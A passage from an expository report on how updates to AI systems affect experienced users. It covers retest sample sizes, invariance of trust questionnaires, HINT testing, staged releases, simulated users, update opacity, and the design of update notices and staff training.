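| Same people on both versions, 20 typical cases on each | About 50 in total |
| Separate groups, ten cases each on which the versions disagree | About 12 per version |

Giving each person more cases does little to reduce the number of people needed. If a different group tested each version, each group would need about 110 people even if everyone made thousands of decisions, because more cases don't remove the differences between people.

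Testing the same people on both versions removes the differences between participants, but only if the update affects everyone about equally. If its effect typically varies by 10 percentage points from person to person, the number of participants needed rises from 50 to about 80. Some variation is likely, since an update does the most harm to people who knew the old version best. Participants also improve with practice, so a second test can hide a drop in performance unless another group repeats the test with the old version.

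The last row assumes that the versions disagree on 20% of cases and that all the harm occurs in those cases. A drop of five points overall is then a drop of 25 points on those cases, from 80% to 55%, which a test with a dozen people per version can detect. A test limited to those cases would miss harm elsewhere, for instance if new explanations made users doubt answers that had not changed. For most updates, though, it is probably the best use of a small group.

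All these figures assume that participants judge different cases drawn from a large pool. If all 160 people judge the same 20 scans, the assessor learns a lot about those scans but much less about others.

### Does a trust score mean the same thing after an update?

Questionnaires take less work than counting right and wrong decisions, so assessors are likely to compare trust scores before and after an update. That comparison requires the questionnaire to measure the same thing in the same way both times, a property called measurement invariance.

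Statisticians commonly model the answer to each question as

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error.

The loading is how strongly the answer depends on trust, and the intercept is the part of the answer that does not depend on trust. Suppose the statement "the system is reliable" has an intercept of 1 and a loading of 0.8. Someone whose trust is 5 will answer 5 on average (1 + 0.8 × 5). An update then stops the program from crashing, and users start to count this as part of being "reliable". If the intercept rises to 1.5, the same person will answer 5.5 on average without trusting the program's advice any more than before.

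Researchers check invariance in three steps, each stricter than the last:

- **Configural invariance:** the same questions group together under the same headings.
- **Metric invariance:** the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare how trust relates to other things.
- **Scalar invariance:** the intercepts are equal too, so researchers can compare average scores.

At each step, researchers force more of the model to be equal and see how much worse it fits the data. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of water and energy saving, uses a common rule that measures of fit may change by no more than 0.01.

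The closest evidence for repeated use comes from *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), in which 770 Italian adults talked to a language model once a week for four weeks and filled in a trust questionnaire before each conversation. The questionnaire passed the scalar test, with a change in fit of exactly 0.010. But the basic statistical model fitted poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.89, where 1 is perfect and researchers often ask for at least 0.95. Each person also kept the same language model for all four weeks, so the result supports comparisons over time but doesn't show what happens when the language model changes.

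Other studies have tested invariance between groups of people. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) found scalar invariance for a questionnaire on students' self-reported reliance between men and women, between students with and without a family history of university, and between science and other subjects. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found that invariance held between genders but only partly between nationalities. A company that compares average trust in two countries after an update could therefore mistake a difference in how people answer for a difference in trust.

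The most widely used trust questionnaire, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, has a more basic problem. It treats trust and distrust as opposites, with seven statements about trust and five about distrust. For *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 people videos of chatbots and self-driving cars that worked well or badly. Treating trust and distrust as separate fitted the answers much better, and the researchers strongly advise against using a single score.

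An update could easily raise both trust and distrust. A user may be impressed by a program's new abilities but also wary because it has become less predictable. If her answers rise by an average of 1 point on the seven trust statements and 1.4 points on the five distrust statements, the average of all 12, with distrust reversed, does not change: (7 × 1 − 5 × 1.4)/12 = 0.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) take a more favourable view of the same questionnaire in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. They also found two groups of statements but still used a single average, which distinguished good systems from bad ones and predicted whether people intended to use them. Their three-statement version, made for studies that need to measure trust often without interrupting people, also predicted people's intention to rely on a system. But the participants were reacting to written or simulated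 situations, and people who intend to follow advice may not do so at work.

A trust questionnaire may measure different things in newcomers and experienced users. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) found two dimensions of trust before use and three after use. The researchers asked about different products at the two stages, so experience may not fully explain the difference. Until someone separates the effect of experience from that of the product, an assessor should be careful about comparing newcomers' trust scores with those of experienced users.

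When assessors ask people about their trust in a system also affects the scores. In *How Can I Trust You?*, an experiment with 20 participants, trust in an automated car fell after a failure but was rising again within ten seconds of the end of the second failure. If assessors ask about trust right after an error with one version and at the end of the day with another, the scores will differ even if the versions are equally good.

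An organisation could test invariance by giving users the same questionnaire before and after an update, but this takes hundreds of respondents. Scharowski and colleagues aimed for 700 responses in each condition. A study with 15 participants can't test invariance, so comparing what people did is safer than comparing how much trust they reported.

### Small tests and HINT

Programmers run regression tests after a change to check that what used to work still does. An organisation can do something similar with people by having a few regular users work through the critical tasks and the known new errors. With 15 participants, a difficulty that affects one user in five has a 96% chance of appearing at least once. But such a test will miss moderate falls in the share of correct decisions. Comparing two groups of 15, with 20 typical cases per person, could reliably detect a fall from 80% only if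 the share dropped to about 62% or lower.

*HINT* (Chen, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022) presents a cheap way to test larger groups, called Human-AI Integration Testing. The developer supplies a working prototype, a realistic task and a plan for how the AI's performance will change. Online workers do the task first without the AI and then several times with it. The software logs what they do, and they answer a short survey after each session. The developer then gets a report showing how their behaviour and opinions changed.

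In the trial, 313 participants used one of two email features over six sessions, the first two without AI. One feature marked messages that mentioned an event, and the other ranked search results. In four of the eight tests, the AI became better or worse halfway through the AI sessions. People using the search feature relied on it more when it improved and less when it got worse. People using the event marker reacted when it got worse but showed no similar change when it improved. One participant wrote, "It was wrong so often I just ignored it." Chen and colleagues suggest that a good search result is easy to recognise, while someone who has stopped trusting event suggestions may not notice when they improve.

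That result matters for updates meant to repair a feature's bad reputation. A test of accuracy alone would show an improvement, but many users might still ignore the feature.

The first sessions, held without AI, also showed that in one comparison the group that received the better AI happened to be worse at the task unaided. Without those sessions, an assessor could easily have blamed the AI for the difference between the groups.

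HINT costs little. Participants earned at most $8 each, so testing 50 people cost no more than $400 before the platform's fees. Nine of the 13 practitioners who saw the reports said they would use the method, but Chen and colleagues did not compare its results with what users did after a release. They cite earlier studies in which online usability tests produced effects of similar size to laboratory tests, but laboratory tests also differ from real work. The sessions in the HINT trial followed one another closely, whereas real users come back over weeks or months. The trial used only novices. Doctors could take part in principle, but they would cost far more.

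### Staged release and usage records

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first. This is the most realistic test because it measures how real users behave when doing their own work. The main uncertainty is whether the first group resembles the rest. Volunteers, for example, may be unusually keen on new software.

It also has practical limits. A hospital with 60 radiologists can give the new version to 30 of them and compare them with the other 30, but at a correlation of 0.1 it would need about 110 in each group to detect a five-point fall, however long it collected data. Comparing each radiologist's results with her own earlier ones would work better. Chen and colleagues add that people's natural tasks vary in difficulty, which makes the results hard to interpret.

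The greater objection is that any errors would affect real patients or customers. Both the National Academies committee and *When benchmark inferences do not compose* oppose using live operation to find out whether a high-stakes system is safe. The paper suggests a shadow phase, in which the new version runs beside ordinary work without affecting the result. At the law firm, lawyers could correct the new version's drafts while the firm sent out memos prepared in the usual way. This would show what errors the new version makes and how long they take to correct, but lawyers may read less carefully when they know nobody will use the draft.

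Usage records from an ordinary release cost even less to collect, though a count of overrides is hard to interpret without knowing the correct answers. HINT can help an organisation choose what to record, because its report shows which logged actions correlate with participants' opinions. If people who open more messages also rate the AI as less useful, the number of messages opened may help indicate how useful people find the AI after release. That link comes from a test with online workers, so the organisation should check it with its own users.

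### Automated assessment

Welzel and colleagues propose that regulators and health-assessment bodies build a shared system for collecting human-factors evidence automatically. Medical software would connect to it, perhaps as a condition of certification. During an announced study, doctors and patients would answer standard questionnaires in the software or on a web page, and the system would combine their answers with usage reports and performance figures. The system would cover all the connected programs at a site, because hospital programs affect one another.

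Such a system could reach far more people after a minor update than a laboratory test could. It might also reveal problems that no single developer would see, such as two programs that each work well but force a nurse to enter the same data twice. Welzel and colleagues acknowledge that repeated pop-up surveys would annoy staff and could add to their stress. They are confident that the technology is ready, but they describe a design and have not tested whether its results predict errors or reliance. The problem of invariance also applies to any part of the system that uses questionnaires.

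### Simulated users

Testing with simulated participants takes the least effort. In the simplest form, an assessor looks at the decisions people made with the old version and assumes they will keep the same habits with the new one. If a radiologist used to ignore the program on scans from an old machine and accept its answers on other scans, the simulated radiologist does the same with the new version. This takes minutes and gives a useful estimate of what would happen if nobody adapted. It doesn't show how quickly people would notice the change, which is often what the assessor most wants to know.

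Developers can also use a language model to simulate a user. It can try thousands of cases overnight and may find confusing screens or instructions. But its response to an update is based on its training data about people in general and whatever the developer tells it about these users, so it lacks the first-hand experience of someone who has spent a year learning where this particular program fails.

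A language model's answers to a trust questionnaire deserve particular caution. In the 2026 study *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, Jung and colleagues gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people, then observed the models in related tasks. The models' ranking by answers did not match their ranking by behaviour, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. If a model's answers are a poor guide to its own behaviour, they are weak evidence of what a nurse will do.

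An organisation can check whether simulated users behave like the real users of its own system. Before its next retest with people, it can run the simulation on the same cases and record how often the simulated users accept correct advice, overrule wrong advice and recover from the change. If these predictions hold over several updates, the simulation could help decide which later updates need a test with people. One accurate prediction would prove little, especially if the update changed nothing that users cared about.

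## What should users be told about an update?

When old habits make experienced users do worse with a new version, the simplest remedy is to tell them what has changed. This is still difficult, because the people who need to know are often busy, and the developers may not be able to describe the change in terms that help with a particular case.

### What is update opacity?

Hatherley defines update opacity as experts' inability to tell, by inspecting a system, why it now gives a different output for the same input than an earlier version did. It is a special case of what philosophers call inference opacity, where experts cannot tell why a model gives a particular output. One reason is that a large model has millions of weights, far more than anyone can keep in mind.

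A doctor can therefore have a good explanation of today's output and still not know why it differs from last month's. Suppose the stroke program recommends transferring a 78-year-old, and shows that age and reduced blood flow counted most. The doctor remembers that in the spring the program advised treating a similar patient locally. The explanation doesn't show whether the new version gives age more weight or the two patients differed in some detail she has forgotten.

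Doctors already have to decide what to do when a program's advice conflicts with their own judgement. Computational reliabilism, a philosophical view, holds that people may accept the output of a system that has proved reliable, which suggests deferring to whichever of the two, doctor or program, is right more often. Hatherley objects that nobody may know which one is, and that the answer may differ between patients in general and a particular group. After an update, doctors also have to weigh the program's new advice against its old advice. Hatherley expects some users to defer to the new version because they are tired or assume that the latest must be the best. He also expects people to relearn a system more slowly when they don't know why it changed, though he offers no experiment on this.

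It can be fair to demand more explanation from software than from people, because a colleague can usually explain a change of mind and a single program can influence millions of decisions. A chatbot can also answer when someone asks why its advice has changed, but without a record of the earlier version and the update it can only guess. Consultants also change their minds without telling anyone, and medical guidelines change for reasons many doctors never learn. Hatherley agrees that this causes trouble too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, advice on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, which left doctors confused and distrustful.

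### Would better explanations help?

The usual remedies for opaque models do little about updates. Many programs add explanations after the fact, such as a coloured overlay marking the parts of a scan that most affected the result. These overlays only approximate how the current version works, and Hatherley cites research in which they looked reassuring even for untrained models. Model cards can compare versions, but developers often neglect to revise them, and overall figures rarely help with an individual patient. Performance tests show whether the new version is more accurate, but the radiologist's results got worse even though her program would have passed such a test.

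He then considers remedies that address the change itself. A "bi-factual" explanation would account for the difference between two things that both happened, such as the different diagnoses that an earlier version and the current version gave to similar patients. When he wrote, few researchers had worked on such explanations. Hemmat and Fatemi's method of subtracting old feature attributions from new ones produces something similar. If age added 0.10 to a patient's old score and 0.25 to the new one, the doctor can see that age accounts for part of the change, but not whether the extra weight is justified. Like other explanations produced after the fact, these would be approximations, and they would give busy people more to read.

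Developers could also issue an "update card" with each release, describing changes in performance, training data, known errors and biases. Hatherley doubts that anyone could keep this up for a system that changes every other day. The cards would also describe the model in general, not its reasoning about a particular case. Compatible training would reduce surprises, but it can make the model somewhat less accurate, and developers can't measure compatibility where experts disagree about the right answers, as with sepsis, which has no universally accepted test.

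Hatherley concludes that until something better exists, an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow, may often be the best choice for high-stakes work. Suppose a rule recommends transfer for patients with a stroke severity score of 10 or more, and an update lowers the threshold to 8 for patients over 75. Anyone can compare the two rules and see which patients now get a different recommendation. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy such models lose. Hatherley argues that a small loss could be worthwhile, because what matters is how well the person and the system perform together.

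In their later account, Ferrario and Hatherley lower the standard for explaining an update. A user needs to know enough about what changed to recognise it, tell others about it and act on it, but she doesn't need a complete causal explanation. A short notice could meet this standard even for a model nobody fully understands.

### Why not disclose everything?

Ferrario and Hatherley describe several ways information about an update can fail to reach the people who need it. The developers may never have recorded it, or they may have put it in a technical document that a doctor has no time to open in an emergency, or written it in terms she doesn't understand. Publishing everything would make the last two problems worse. A loan officer gains nothing from learning that an overnight retraining shifted the model's weights, or that developers corrected a mistake in their validation procedure.

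Suppose a hospital uses 20 programs, each updated twice a month, and staff receive a notice every time. That makes 480 notices a year. If one in 40 affects a nurse's work, only 12 of them matter to her, and she will probably stop reading them long before the end of the year.

Ferrario and Hatherley want users to be notified only of updates that move the system's profile beyond the threshold. Users who are told nothing keep relying on what they learned about the old version, but stopping updates to avoid this would let the system deteriorate as the incoming data change.

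Providers of hosted models now disclose little about the points that matter to users. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of the nine companies they examined keep a public changelog, mostly for new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) document changes in how existing versions behave, and two flag changes relevant to safety. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. Two companies publish their changelog in a format that software can read, so a customer could have each entry sent automatically to the person responsible. Most organisations that use a hosted model will have to write their own notices, based on their own tests.

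### A different notice for each reader

In the stroke example, the provider retrains the program after eight months of use. Scans made with the new scanner software carry extra weight in the training data, which changes how much the program relies on maps of blood flow in the brain, so it recommends transfer more often for some older patients with moderate strokes. No law requires a new assessment here, and the doctors have only minutes to decide on each patient.

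Ferrario and Hatherley propose separate but connected notices. The table applies their suggestions to this update.

| Reader | Form | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor on duty | Banner in the program, with a summary one tap away | Date of the update; which recommendations changed, for which patients and in which direction; what this means for the work |
| Managers responsible for oversight | Structured summary | Changes in accuracy for each patient group; how often the program now makes each recommendation; the reason for the update in plain language |
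| Auditors | Full log | Technical details of the update, test results and the documents that show compliance |

The sample banner gives the date and adds, "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." This is short enough to read in an emergency, but it leaves out the direction of the change. A doctor who doesn't tap for details can't tell whether to expect too many transfers or too few. The banner could instead read "Now recommends transfer more often for patients over 75 with moderate strokes", which is hardly longer and much more useful.

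A notice should also cover both improvements and new errors. After her program's update, the radiologist and the program got only 94 of 100 scans right, because she accepted six new errors. If the developer tells her only that the program can now read the old machine's ten scans, she will stop reading those herself and accept all the program's answers, but she will still get only 94 right. If the developer also tells her that the six errors are all among the eight scans of patients with metal implants, she can read those eight herself and get all 100 right.

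### Who answers for harm?

Ferrario and Hatherley extend the stroke example to a case where a patient is harmed. Four days after the update, a registrar (a doctor in specialist training) orders monitoring for a patient who should have gone to a specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The registrar didn't know that the program had begun to treat older patients differently. The provider can show that the program stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the program arrived. Neither can show that the registrar had usable information about the change when she made the decision.

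Under this proposal, the provider sends the notice, the hospital acknowledges it, and frontline staff get a version suited to their role. If the provider decides a change is too small for a notice, it has to document that decision, and reviewers can later question it. After an accident, investigators could establish who knew what and when.

An acknowledgement proves only that someone received the notice. Ferrario and Hatherley go too far when they write that decisions made after an acknowledged disclosure are made under conditions of appropriate reliance. A registrar working at three in the morning may tap a banner just to clear it from the scan, and the provider and the hospital might then use her tap to shift the blame to her. To get evidence that staff understand an update, a hospital has to check, for instance by asking them what the new version would recommend for one or two sample patients.

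It is unclear in the example whether the program recommended monitoring or the registrar overruled a recommendation to transfer, and an investigator would need to know which. In the first case the program gave bad advice. In the second, the registrar may have dismissed good advice, taking it for one of the many extra transfer recommendations the program had started to make. The log should therefore record the update, the program's output for each patient, and what the doctor did with that output.

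### Showing the change instead of describing it

A notice can include examples, and Solomon and colleagues tested which examples help people judge an update. They recruited 308 people online and analysed data from 280, excluding those who gave no relevant feedback or failed an attention check. Participants trained a software agent to play a simple game on a grid. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every move.

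After a tutorial, a quiz and three practice games, each participant went through five rounds of updates. In each round they watched the agent play and marked the moves they would have made differently. The software then picked the agent that best matched all their corrections so far from a set of pre-trained agents. The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. The next step differed by group.

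| Group | People | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 69 | A message that the agent had changed, with no choice about accepting it |
| Same case | 62 | Old and new agents side by side on the board they had just corrected |
| Random case | 76 | Both agents on a board drawn at random from a set of 18 |
| Greatest contrast | 73 | Both agents on the board where their scores differed most |

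Everyone except the notice-only group then chose which agent to keep. The updates often failed to help. In the notice-only group, 74% of updates raised the score on the board the participant had corrected, but only 65% raised the average over all 18 boards.

When an update made the agent worse overall, participants who saw the greatest contrast chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the same case replayed chose correctly 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. The software had chosen the new agent because it matched the participant's corrections, so a replay of the corrected board showed the agent where it was most likely to look good, which probably explains the result. The replay worked best for judging the corrected board itself. After helpful updates, participants who saw the replay made the right choice for that board 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% in the greatest-contrast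 group.

Demonstrating a new version on the complaint that prompted it has the same flaw as the replay. A hospital might report that the stroke program misreads scans from a new machine. If the provider responds by showing the corrected output for those scans, doctors will see that their complaint has been dealt with but won't learn about the older patients whose recommendations have changed.

Participants did not prefer the more useful demonstration. Average satisfaction was 4.98 for the same-case replay, 4.90 for the greatest contrast and 4.61 for a random case, and the differences were not statistically significant. The same-case replay scored higher than the other two on one question, whether the demonstration had helped participants see how their feedback changed the agent. An organisation that asks staff which notice they like best could therefore choose one that hides harmful changes.

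The effect on reliance was less clear. After the five rounds, participants decided whether they or the agent would play a final game for a bonus. More people chose the agent in the greatest-contrast group than in any other, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the random-case group (p = 0.02). It was not significant at the usual 5% level in comparison with the same-case group (p = 0.068) or the notice-only group (p = 0.078), even though Solomon and colleagues used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. In the greatest-contrast group, people who chose the agent had better agents than people who didn't, which is a better sign of calibrated reliance. The other groups showed no such difference.

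The participants were not experts, and a grid game is far simpler than a hospital. The rules also scored every outcome, so it was always clear which agent was better. To find the cases of greatest contrast in medicine, a developer needs past patients for whom the right decision is known.

The most striking case can also mislead users. Suppose that after an update the agent scores one point lower on 17 of 18 boards and five points higher on the other. Its average score falls by about 0.7 points, but the board with the greatest contrast shows a large improvement. A provider could avoid this by showing several cases, including gains and losses, and stating how common each kind is. For the stroke program, the provider might show the old and new recommendations for three past patients and state that the program now recommends transfer for 26% of patients instead of 20%.

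### Do notices work for experienced users?

In Mohanty and colleagues' diary study, experienced users who knew only that the website had a new model formed conflicting theories about it. One speculated that the model could read writing on the photographs. No group received a fuller announcement, so we can't tell from the study how much more information would have been enough. Mohanty and colleagues explain that developers say so little because describing a model's new strengths and weaknesses would require testing it in every field where people use it, which is often impractical.

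Solomon and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Pareek and colleagues in which merely telling people that a model had been updated could help restore their trust after the model had failed. Restored trust benefits users only if the update fixed the failure. Otherwise, the notice encourages them to rely on a system that is as bad as before.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues conclude from reactions on Reddit that providers should announce only what users can use at launch, and should keep following reactions afterwards. They also suggest presenting a release together with a concrete use, as Anthropic did with Claude 4 and its programming tool. The advice is sensible, but it comes from observing different releases, and nobody tested different announcements of the same model.

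Most of this evidence comes from online participants, hobbyists and people who post about chatbots. Ferrario and Hatherley leave testing notices in high-stakes work to future research. A retest with professionals could include such a test with little extra effort. Assessors would give experienced users the new version with no notice, a general notice, a specific notice, or a specific notice with example cases, and compare their decisions. The test should include cases where the program's answer has not changed, because a warning may also make people doubt advice that is as good as before.

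### Can training keep up with updates?

An organisation can retrain its staff as well as notify them of an update. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the longer version of their study, Bansal and colleagues object to relying on this because updates may come too often for repeated training to be practical, and because developers can't explain many of the changes in terms people understand.

The first objection is strong if every update requires training. If 200 nurses attend a half-hour session after each monthly update, the hospital loses 1,200 working hours a year. Limiting training to updates that cross the threshold for a notice would reduce this to 200 hours if there were two such updates a year.

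Describing an update's new errors is less useful when they depend on something users cannot see. In the sorting game, workers could see an object's colour, shape and size, but only Marvin, the AI, had information about its contents. If Marvin fails on blue squares, and after an update fails only on small blue squares, one sentence is enough to explain the change. If its errors depend on the contents, workers cannot tell which objects to check, however the change is described. The same may be true of a program that responds to patterns in a scan too faint for a radiologist to see. The developer can still report how often the new errors occur, but that only helps users decide how careful to be in general.

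Bansal and colleagues reply that compatible updates reduce the need for training because they leave less to explain. In the sorting game described earlier, a worker who isn't told about the compatible update keeps checking a few objects unnecessarily, which costs her 0.2 cents a round. Not being told about an incompatible update costs her 3.2 cents a round in the worst case, 16 times as much.

Real updates are rarely fully compatible, so some new errors will remain, but there may be few enough to teach directly. In version 3.2 of the maintenance tool, nine of the 12 known new errors concerned pumps installed before 2005, so a notice asking staff to check the rankings of those pumps would cover those nine. The other three may have no clear pattern, but staff could still look at them as examples. Going through all 12 at two minutes each would take 24 minutes and would also show the trainer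 whether staff now know when to overrule the tool.
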